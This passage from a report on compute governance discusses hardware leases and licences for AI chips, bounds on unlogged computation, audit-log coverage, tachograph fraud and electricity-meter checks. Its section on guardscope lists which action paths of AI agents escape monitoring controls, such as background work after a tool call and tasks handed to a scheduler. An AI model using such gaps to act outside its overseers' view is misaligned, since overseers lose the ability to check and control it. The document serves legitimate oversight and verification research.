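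Only a few companies would have to cooperate. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

Within one country, a cloud provider might be able to report on its customers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that rival countries may not agree on anyone to trust with such detailed access. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect chip-level rules to be most useful in international agreements (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025).

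### How a lease would work

A *lease* is permission to compute for a limited time or to perform a limited number of operations. Suppose each AI chip contains a small protected processor with its own signing key, which the owner can neither read nor reprogram. A design that combines features of several proposals would work like this:

1. The protected processor counts every operation the chip performs.
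2. Before the lease ends, the recorder gives the protected processor the current log head.
3. The protected processor signs the chip's identity, the count, the log head and a new random number.
4. The server sends this message to an outside verifier, along with the new log entries.
5. The verifier checks that the new log extends the old one and that its entries account for the increase in the count.
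6. The verifier signs an acknowledgement that includes the random number, and this starts a new lease.
7. If no valid acknowledgement arrives in time, the protected processor blocks a function that the chip needs for computing.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old acknowledgement. A missed acknowledgement stops the work instead of only raising an alarm, as a missed heartbeat does. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that the chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

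This count can expose a job that the recorder skipped because the count goes up whenever the chip computes, unlike a hardware counter that goes up only when the recorder increments it. Suppose the ten-job server has one AI chip, and its jobs took 200 hours of computing, including 40 for job 7. If the recorder leaves out job 7, the log accounts for 160 hours but the count corresponds to 200. The verifier can then refuse a new lease until the owner explains the other 40 hours.

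### How much work could go unlogged?

The owner can do the most unlogged work if she disconnects the chips just after they start a new lease. The verifier has already received the log up to that point. From then on, each chip can run at full speed until its lease ends, so the unlogged work W is at most:

W ≤ N × r × L

Here N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and L is the lease length in seconds.

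*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a speed of 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. At that speed, a chip with a ten-minute lease could perform 10^15 × 600 = 6 × 10^17 unlogged operations, and a data centre with 100,000 such chips could perform 6 × 10^22.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The table compares the bound for 100,000 chips with that threshold.

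| Length of lease | Most unlogged work | Share of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^23 | 3.6% |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 | 86% |
| 1 week | 6 × 10^25 | 605% |

A ten-minute lease would therefore make it very hard to hide a large training run. The largest runs may be well above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, and the ten-minute bound is only 0.06% of that. But the same bound is about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so a ten-minute gap could still hide a useful amount of smaller-scale work.

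The bound holds only if the lease starts when the chip signs its message. If it started when the acknowledgement arrived, the owner could have the chip sign early, hold back the acknowledgement until the old lease had almost expired, and nearly double the unlogged work. A new lease must also replace whatever remains of the old one, because otherwise the owner could save up permission for later.

Gaps also add up if the verifier renews the lease after each one without requiring the missing entries. At ten minutes each, 167 gaps would be enough for 10^25 operations, which would take less than six months at one gap a day.

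### Which designs depend on the log?

Most proposals use *offline licensing*, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence but doesn't need a constant internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip.

In this version, a regulator signs a licence, a small file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names it, and that it hasn't used the licence before. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last nearly six days at two billion cycles a second.

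This basic design does not depend on a log, so an owner who recorded no jobs could keep computing as long as the regulator kept sending licences. She could also stockpile licences and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones.

Two other proposals from 2024 also stop or slow a chip because it lacks a licence:

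- CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, comes from a US think tank, the Center for a New American Security. It describes a security module that blocks a chip without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of an owner who won't take part in a legally required check.
- RAND, a US research organisation, studied a scheme in which an expired licence cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar licence for a fixed amount of work, measured in operations or memory transfers.

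Shavit's earlier proposal includes a variant in which the chip stops when logs are missing. At random moments, the firmware freezes the chip and computes a hash of the model weights (the numbers the model has learned so far) in its memory. It signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The chip can resume only after the server acknowledges receipt. In another variant, the chip stores the hash for a later inspection and continues without waiting.

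The waiting variant would stop some unlogged jobs sooner than others. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, so among 100,000 chips, one would freeze about every nine seconds. If the acknowledgements stopped, a training run that needed all the chips would soon stall, because the others would have to wait for the frozen one. But chips working independently could each continue for ten days on average.

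More recent designs connect the licence to the log. Petrie and Aarne propose a *guarantee processor*, which monitors an AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They suggest that new licences could depend on auditors having received evidence that recent work followed the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that record their work in signed certificates and slow down unless a verifier periodically checks the certificates and confirms compliance.

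| Proposal | What the chip needs to continue | Would missing logs stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit, waiting variant | Acknowledgement of its latest snapshot | Yes, at the next snapshot |
| Petrie, firmware design | Unused licence | Only if the regulator withholds licences |
| CNAS | Current firmware and licence | Only if the regulator withholds licences |
| RAND's 2024 study | Current licence | Only if the regulator withholds licences |
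| Petrie and Aarne | Licence that can depend on evidence | Yes, if the licensing rules require evidence |
| Baker and colleagues | Confirmation based on certificates | Yes, the chip would slow down |

In the last two designs, the chip checks only that the licence or confirmation is genuine. It can't tell whether the verifier examined the log, so a verifier that renews automatically would make the rule useless.

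In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Three include offline licensing, four include kill switches, and seven include on-site inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world without relying on the AI chips. The monitoring provides evidence for later checks but doesn't stop the chips.

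### What exists in December 2026

Chips on the market already have some of the necessary parts. Nvidia's H100 accepts only firmware with a valid signature and can block a return to older versions. It can also sign statements about its own configuration, a feature called *attestation*. Ansari reports that the H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power. However, Nvidia built the counters to help find software faults, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a determined owner. Hardware licences also have a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

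Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of their system that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, but the complete system, with a protected count and licences that depend on a log, is still a design. Ansari says on-chip counting of work and built-in off switches still need research and development. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years, and that wide deployment would take about four more years.

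Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen of these servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

US legislation also focuses on location. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,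 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

The bill isn't yet law. In mid-November, Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the government up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips, such as location signals or periodic inspections, that shows whether someone has diverted them. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner could prepare for predictable inspections. Even a strict version of this requirement would show where a chip is but not whether its log is complete.

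### Outages and essential services

With a short lease, a minor network fault can cause an expensive interruption. If 100,000 chips each renew every ten minutes, they need 14.4 million renewals a day. If one renewal in a million fails, about 14 chips stop each day, and each could hold up a training run that uses all 100,000. Chips can avoid most of these stops by starting to renew several minutes early and retrying after a failure, but this wouldn't help in an outage lasting hours.

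Petrie's 2025 design uses licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection. In an emergency, they could use satellite links or carry the requests and licences on storage devices. But a one-day licence would let 100,000 chips perform 86% of the computation needed to reach the AI Act's threshold without logging it. The verifier's equipment could instead be placed inside the data centre. Ten-minute licences could then be renewed without the internet, but someone would have to guard the equipment from the owner.

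Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would keep some services running. At 1% of normal speed, however, 100,000 chips could still perform 10^18 operations a second. In about 17 hours they would exceed the unlogged work that a ten-minute lease allows, and in 116 days they would reach 10^25 operations. Exempting 1,000 of the chips, for instance to run hospital systems, would allow the same amount of unlogged work. A chip without a current licence could instead keep running essential services but block large training runs, if it can distinguish between them.

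### Who could switch the chips off?

A government that controls the licences could shut down another country's computing by refusing to renew them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this power as an advantage, a "pause button" for governments to use if AI development becomes too dangerous. Ansari considers it the main political obstacle, because many countries won't accept a foreign government having that power.

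One remedy is to require approval from several countries. Suppose five countries hold keys and a licence needs three signatures. No country could stop the chips alone, because the other four could still approve a licence. But any three could also license a chip whose log is missing. Requiring four signatures would make that harder, but any two countries could then block a licence. According to Ansari, no one has built a prototype of this shared control or worked out what should happen when a country doesn't respond.

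Baker and colleagues propose that the owner's country issue the licences from a small group of its own chips, with the verifier monitoring every message to and from those chips. The verifier could then learn of each licence but couldn't block it. This answers the objection about foreign control, but missing logs would no longer stop the work.

Criminals or hostile states could also attack the licensing system. They could destroy every copy of the signing key, which would stop chips worldwide as their licences ran out, or steal the key and license any chip. Petrie recommends encrypted backup keys in different places, several signatures on each licence and separate keys for different batches of chips. An attacker who merely blocked a verifier's connection could stop every chip that relied on that verifier within one lease period. Independent verifiers on separate networks would reduce this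 risk. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post in August 2025 that chips shouldn't have kill switches because hackers would exploit them.

### Chips already in use

New rules for chips wouldn't automatically apply to the millions that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which between hundreds of thousands and several million have no known owner. A million chips as fast as the H100, if used together, could perform 10^25 operations in under three hours.

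Firmware updates could add licences to some older chips. Petrie's 2024 proposal would encourage owners to install the update by making it a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. An owner who plans to hide her work has little reason to install it. She could also go back to the previous version unless her chip's protection against older firmware is switched on.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build new protections into all leading chips. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. To shorten the wait, they suggest replacing the network card that connects each AI chip to the others. A protected card could monitor the data passing through it and wouldn't require a new AI chip.

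### Tampering with the chip

The owner has the chip in her building and may have years to try to tamper with it. If she can disable the count or the stop function, the bound on unlogged work no longer applies.

Petrie's 2025 design addresses this by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences separately and controls a small function that the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Each block's allowance also returns to zero when the power goes off, so the owner can't restore an old allowance by restarting the chip.

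Existing hardware gives reason for caution. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have broken security features from leading companies. They cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after production, so they might have to replace millions of chips.

If inspectors can visit, the chip may not need to withstand every attack, because a seal that shows tampering can be enough to deter an owner who wants to appear honest. Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of about 10^25 operations within a month. This assumes that the chips save the random snapshots he proposes.

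Inspections wouldn't stop an owner who openly breaks an agreement and refuses entry. For this case, Petrie and Aarne propose enclosures that permanently disable the chip when someone opens them. They think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

The verifier must also be confident that the factory made the chip as designed. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that no single technique can establish this. If two countries can't agree on a chip they both trust, they can at least agree to switch the chips off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could confirm the chips are off from a data centre's power use, without relying on the chips themselves.

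### Does the count show what the work was for?

A count of 10^20 operations could come from training an AI model or from simulating the climate. Shavit acknowledges that a chip has no simple way to tell these apart. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

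The count does force the owner to account for all the work somewhere in her log. If she leaves out job 7, she has to add its 40 hours to other jobs, perhaps by claiming that job 8 took 52 hours when it took 12. The verifier could catch this by running parts of job 8 again, but Baker and colleagues warn that an owner could submit a program with unnecessary calculations to make the longer time look genuine. They suggest checking the program for such padding, and consider this one of the harder problems.

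A rule on the size of AI models also requires a total for each model, and adding up the totals that chips send each other can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip adds the total it receives to its own, chip A ends up with 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each chip send a list of the chips' separate counts along with its data. A chip that receives a list keeps the highest count it has seen for each chip, so chip A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B.

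An owner could still train a model up to a permitted limit, save it, and load it again as if it were ordinary outside data, which would restart the model's count at zero. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's approval for large amounts of outside data or a long delay before the chips can use it. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, they estimate that an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 this way.

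## How can work on a path that nobody logs be found?

An inspector can find unlogged work only through its effects outside the log, as measured by the operating system, a second sensor or the electricity meter, for example. She compares these measurements with what the log accounts for. If the difference is larger than the measurement error, the log is missing something.

Receipts, heartbeats and hardware counters cover only events that reach a recorder, so they cannot reveal a job that someone starts another way. The fault tests in *No Decision Without a Record*, for instance, covered calls made through Oathpost's client library but not calls that reach Oathpost through a gateway or a network proxy.

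### One checkpoint that nothing can avoid

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a part of a computer system that checks programs' attempts to use data or devices. He required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that every access pass through it, and that it be small enough to test thoroughly. Engineers now call the second requirement *complete mediation*. For a log, it means every action within the stated scope must pass through the recorder.

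Tests can disprove complete mediation by finding one unlogged route, but they cannot prove it. To prove it, an engineer would have to list every route by which work can start and show that each one leads to the recorder. Even on a single server, people can start jobs directly, schedule them for later or run them inside a program that is already running. A whole site adds other machines and network connections, and any software update may create a new route. The owner usually knows the site best, so an inspector may have to rely on the owner's list.

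A recorder in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers many more paths than one inside a single application, because programs need the kernel to open a file or a network connection.

### Events lost before an entry exists

A recorder in the right place still misses any event its settings exclude. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, collected 164 published programs that exploit weaknesses in the Linux kernel. They listed the system calls in each program and checked which of those calls each of seven audit rulesets would record. Five of the seven came from security standards, one from a Microsoft product and one from earlier research.

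The best ruleset covered an average of 15.4% of an exploit's system calls, and the worst covered 9.8%. Five of the seven rulesets covered no calls at all for more than 40% of the exploits. The exploits were demonstrations that weren't designed to avoid logging, so a careful intruder could probably avoid more of it. The researchers compared lists of calls without running the attacks, so the figures measure only what the rules cover and leave out any further records lost on a busy machine.

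Administrators record so little because recording everything is slow. The exploits used 146 different system calls, so Gandhi and colleagues concluded that an audit system has to log all system calls to catch most attacks. When they set Auditd, the standard Linux audit program, to log every call, its overhead reached 261% on Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory.

The recorder also has to protect each entry before an intruder can delete it. HardLog, an earlier design, saves entries to a protected storage device. It saves the entries for 11 kinds of system call before the call proceeds, and the rest within 15 milliseconds. On Gandhi and colleagues' test machine, a simple attack needed only about 5 milliseconds to load and overwrite a chosen part of memory.

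Their own system, OmniLog, closes this window by protecting every entry before the event happens:

1. A program makes a system call, and the operating system writes a log entry for it.
2. A monitor with higher privileges than the operating system copies the entry into memory that the operating system can't reach.
3. The operating system carries out the call.
4. A second protected component later moves the entries to a drive that the operating system can't reach either.

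The record of a break-in is therefore already out of the intruder's reach when he takes over the kernel, however fast he is. If the protected memory fills up, OmniLog makes programs wait until it has saved some entries, so it doesn't drop any.

Across eight common programs, OmniLog had an average overhead of 3.6% on an ordinary PC processor and 3.2% on an Arm processor while logging every system call. Auditd's overheads were 28.7% and 29.3%. As a stand-in for HardLog, the researchers used a version of Auditd that discards each entry right after writing it. They consider this version faster than HardLog, and its overhead on the PC was 5.5%.

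OmniLog slowed some programs much more than the average. SQLite, a small database, made more than 550,000 system calls per second on each processor core without logging, but only about 295,000 with OmniLog. Log size varied even more. For Memcached, OmniLog's compact entries took up 778 MiB, compared with 3.3 GiB for Auditd with the research ruleset. For SQLite, OmniLog's log was 5.9 GiB and Auditd's only 11 MiB, because the ruleset excluded the calls SQLite uses most to read and write its files.

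A program can also cause losses by producing events faster than the audit system can handle them. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) calls this the "super producer" threat and proposes NoDrop to counter it. According to Zhao and colleagues, NoDrop uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds the logs. Their own system, Nitro, reduces these losses with better buffering. They argue that NoDrop, HardLog and OmniLog all slow a machine substantially under heavy load. OmniLog's result with SQLite supports this, but its results with most other programs do not.

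These systems protect an owner against intruders, but they don't protect an inspector if the owner is dishonest. OmniLog, for example, relies on trustworthy administrators to set it up and on the operating system to write correct entries until an intruder breaks in.

### Measuring what a recorder covers

One measure of coverage is the share of expected events that have a matching record. If a scheduler started ten jobs and the log contains nine of them, coverage is 90%. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes such a measure for AI agents and points out that nobody can calculate it without first defining which events to expect. An eleventh job that bypassed the scheduler wouldn't be on the list of expected events, so coverage would still be 90%. The paper therefore concludes that even good coverage figures can't establish that nothing happened outside the system.

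A better test takes its list of events from a sensor that doesn't depend on the recorder. Dai and colleagues did this for AI coding tools' records, using a separate ledger. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) apply the idea in *guardscope* to software that checks or blocks AI agents' actions. They identified 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none to one in the kernel. They then worked out which paths each arrangement should cover.

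To test this, their software replays the same 15 actions on each arrangement. No AI model takes part, so every run is identical. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and the software compares the sensor's record with the control's to class each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. Before every run, the software submits an action that the control must refuse. Without this step, a control that hadn't finished starting up would appear to have been bypassed.

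| Where the control sits | Paths it should always check | Actions it checked in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of all tools, with other network traffic blocked | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| The agent's own software, plus a gateway | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| The kernel | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Each of the three arrangements checked seven of the 15 actions. The first two checked the seven tool calls. The first also blocked two network connections, while in the second, the other eight actions, including file writes and new programs, all took effect unchecked. The kernel control, a product called ActPlane, checked none of the tool calls but checked every other action except one network message. A gateway and ActPlane together would therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

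ActPlane's result also shows that a product can fall far short of what its position in the system allows. A kernel control should be able to observe 13 of the paths, but it checks only the kinds of event its developers have written a detector for. Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. The kernel also provides less context, since an inspector can learn from it which file a program opened but not which tool or conversation led the program to open it.

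Five of the 15 paths avoid every control outside the kernel. They include background work that continues after a tool call ends and tasks that an agent hands to a separate scheduling program. Most of the products the researchers classified operate at points with narrow coverage.

The test exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 rest on analysis. The researchers compiled the list of paths themselves with help from two AI models, and it may be incomplete. The test measured only whether a control examined an action, so an action that "passed" may still have been unsafe. Still, a customer could ask a vendor to publish results from this kind of test, which would be more informative than a claim that the product logs everything.

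### The trucks that seemed to stand still

Road transport has dealt with a similar problem for years. European law normally limits truck and bus drivers to nine hours of driving a day, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). A *tachograph* in the vehicle records driving and rest, and inspectors check its records. Drivers and their employers can earn more by exceeding the limit, so some have a reason to hide driving time.

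A digital tachograph uses a motion sensor to detect when the truck is moving. A magnet can disturb that sensor so that the tachograph records a moving truck as stationary. Nobody has altered the record, and the tachograph is working as designed, but data about the driving never reached it.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) responded with three technical requirements, which applied from October 2012:

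- The tachograph must compare the motion sensor's data with at least one independent source.
- If the sensor shows zero speed but another source shows movement for more than a minute, the tachograph must record a "vehicle motion conflict".
- The sensor must either resist magnetic fields or cause the tachograph to record a fault when a magnet disturbs it.

The regulation did not require owners to replace older tachographs that worked, so many trucks still relied on a single source. The tachograph also keeps only the longest conflict from each of the last ten days that had one and the five longest from the past year, so an inspector may learn that a conflict occurred without getting a full history.

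"Smart" tachographs, required in new vehicles since June 2019, use satellite positioning as the second source. Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018) describe the comparison in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*. Every ten seconds, the tachograph calculates the difference between the speed from the vehicle's own sensor and the speed from the satellite receiver. It takes the last 30 differences, discards the six largest and averages the other 24. If the average exceeds 10 km/h, it records a conflict.

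Suppose a truck is travelling at 80 km/h and someone makes its sensor report zero. After nine false readings, the tachograph discards six and averages the remaining three with 21 correct ones:

(3 × 80 + 21 × 0) / 24 = 10 km/h

This only equals the threshold, but the tenth false reading raises the average to 13.3 km/h. The tachograph therefore detects the conflict after about 100 seconds. Discarding the largest differences prevents a few bad measurements from causing an alarm. A sensor that always read 8 km/h too low would escape detection, but it wouldn't make a long drive look like a rest.

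Borio and colleagues collected more than ten hours of data from three vehicles, including trips through tunnels where the satellite signal disappeared. The test caused no false alarms. However, the vehicles weren't heavy trucks, and ten hours is too short to rule out rare false alarms across millions of tachographs. To cheat, someone would have to falsify both speeds and keep them consistent. Blocking the satellite signal is easier, but it leaves a long gap that inspectors can question.

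Evidence that the second source has reduced cheating is much weaker. In the year to March 2017, British inspectors made 223,000 roadside checks and found 440 tachograph offences in foreign vehicles. They suspected cheating in another 400 foreign trucks but couldn't prove it. Overall detections of cheating rose by 21% from the year before, according to Transport Operator's *‘Undetectable’ tacho cheating by foreign operators* (2017). The rise could reflect more cheating, better detection or a better choice of trucks to stop, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

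A specialist quoted in Transport Engineer's *do you feel lucky* says that this fraud is easier to detect on trucks whose tachograph also receives a second motion signal from the anti-lock brakes. But some cheats have moved to other methods. The BBC's *Rise in lorry tachograph tampering on UK roads* describes "interrupters" that switch the tachograph off. Inspectors suspected that haulage bosses were behind some of them, because the devices are complicated to install and often turned up in several trucks from one company.

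### Comparing a log with an electricity meter

An inspector can apply the same idea to a data centre, because computing uses electricity whether or not anyone records it. She adds up the energy that the logged jobs should have used and compares the total with the meter. The log fails the test if:

M − L > U

M is the measured total, L is the total the log accounts for, and U is the uncertainty. L has to include cooling, idle machines and other normal uses. U covers errors in the meter and in the estimate of L, and is taken as given here.

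On the ten-job server, job 7 accounted for 40 of the 200 hours of computing. Suppose the server draws 10 kW while it computes and, for simplicity, nothing when idle. The meter then shows 2,000 kWh. If the recorder leaves out job 7, the log accounts for only 1,600 kWh, leaving 400 kWh unexplained. With an uncertainty of 2%, or 40 kWh, the inspector can tell that work is missing, but could not detect the omission of a job shorter than four hours.

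On a large site, a lot of equipment can go unnoticed within a small percentage uncertainty in power draw. If a site draws 20 MW with an uncertainty of 2%, the margin is 0.4 MW, enough to power about 285 AI accelerators at 1.4 kW each. The next table shows how the margin depends on the uncertainty. The last column gives the time these accelerators would need to reach 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for its extra duties, assuming each performs 10^15 operations per second.

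| Uncertainty | Power that can go unnoticed | Accelerators | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 MW | 71 | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 0.2 MW | 142 | 2.2 years |
| 2% | 0.4 MW | 285 | 1.1 years |
| 5% | 1 MW | 714 | 5 months |

The test would therefore expose an unlogged training run that used a large part of the site, but not a small project that ran for a year. Faster or more efficient chips would shorten the times.

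Measuring for longer reduces random errors, which partly cancel out over many readings, but it doesn't reduce a constant bias. If a meter always reads 2% too low, a year of readings will also be 2% too low, and an owner who discovers this can use the unmeasured 2% every day.

Metering parts of the site separately can also help. Suppose the site has 20 halls, each drawing 1 MW, and each hall's meter has an uncertainty of 2%, or 20 kW. An owner could hide 14 accelerators in each hall, or 280 in total, without failing the test in any hall. But if the meters' errors are independent, they partly cancel when the inspector adds up the 20 surpluses. The combined uncertainty is √20 × 20 kW, or about 89 kW, well below the 392 kW that the hidden accelerators draw. This wouldn't work if the meters all came from the same manufacturer and shared a fault.

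Chips that count their own work would allow the same comparison in operations instead of kilowatt-hours. Using both measures makes cheating harder, because an owner who tampers with a chip's count still has to supply the chip with electricity.

### What a surplus can and can't show

If U allows for all normal variation, a surplus larger than U shows that the site did work its log doesn't account for, but not what that work was. The extra electricity might have gone to a forbidden training run, a harmless test by an engineer, or ordinary jobs that a faulty recorder lost.

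A passed test doesn't prove that the log is complete. As in Zhao's argument about two histories with the same records, the inspector can't rule out a hidden job whose energy use falls within the uncertainty. The owner can also hide a larger one by padding the logged jobs, as she could with a chip's own count, or by overstating the power needed for cooling. If she claims too much, the log will account for more energy than the site used. The inspector should therefore investigate a large shortfall in metered energy as well as a surplus, because a shortfall could mean that the log contains false entries or that some electricity bypassed the meter.

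### The meters can miss things too

An unmetered generator or power line is an unlogged path for electricity. An owner could also delete the newest readings, replace a meter's data with an older copy or disconnect the meter for a weekend. Meter readings therefore need the same protections as a log of jobs, including heartbeats and checkpoints held by an outsider.

Ordinary electricity meters keep a running total that only increases, much like a hardware counter. If readings stop arriving for a day but the meter keeps running, the next reading still includes that day's energy. The inspector can't tell when during the gap the site used the energy, but still knows the total.

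The electricity supplier's own meter can serve as a second writer, because the supplier wants to charge for every kilowatt-hour. It doesn't record electricity that the owner generates on the site, so the inspector also needs to meter any generators, solar panels and batteries. Finding them all is another complete mediation problem, but easier than listing every way to start a program. Equipment that draws 0.4 MW needs substantial cables and cooling, which an inspector can look for by walking around the building.
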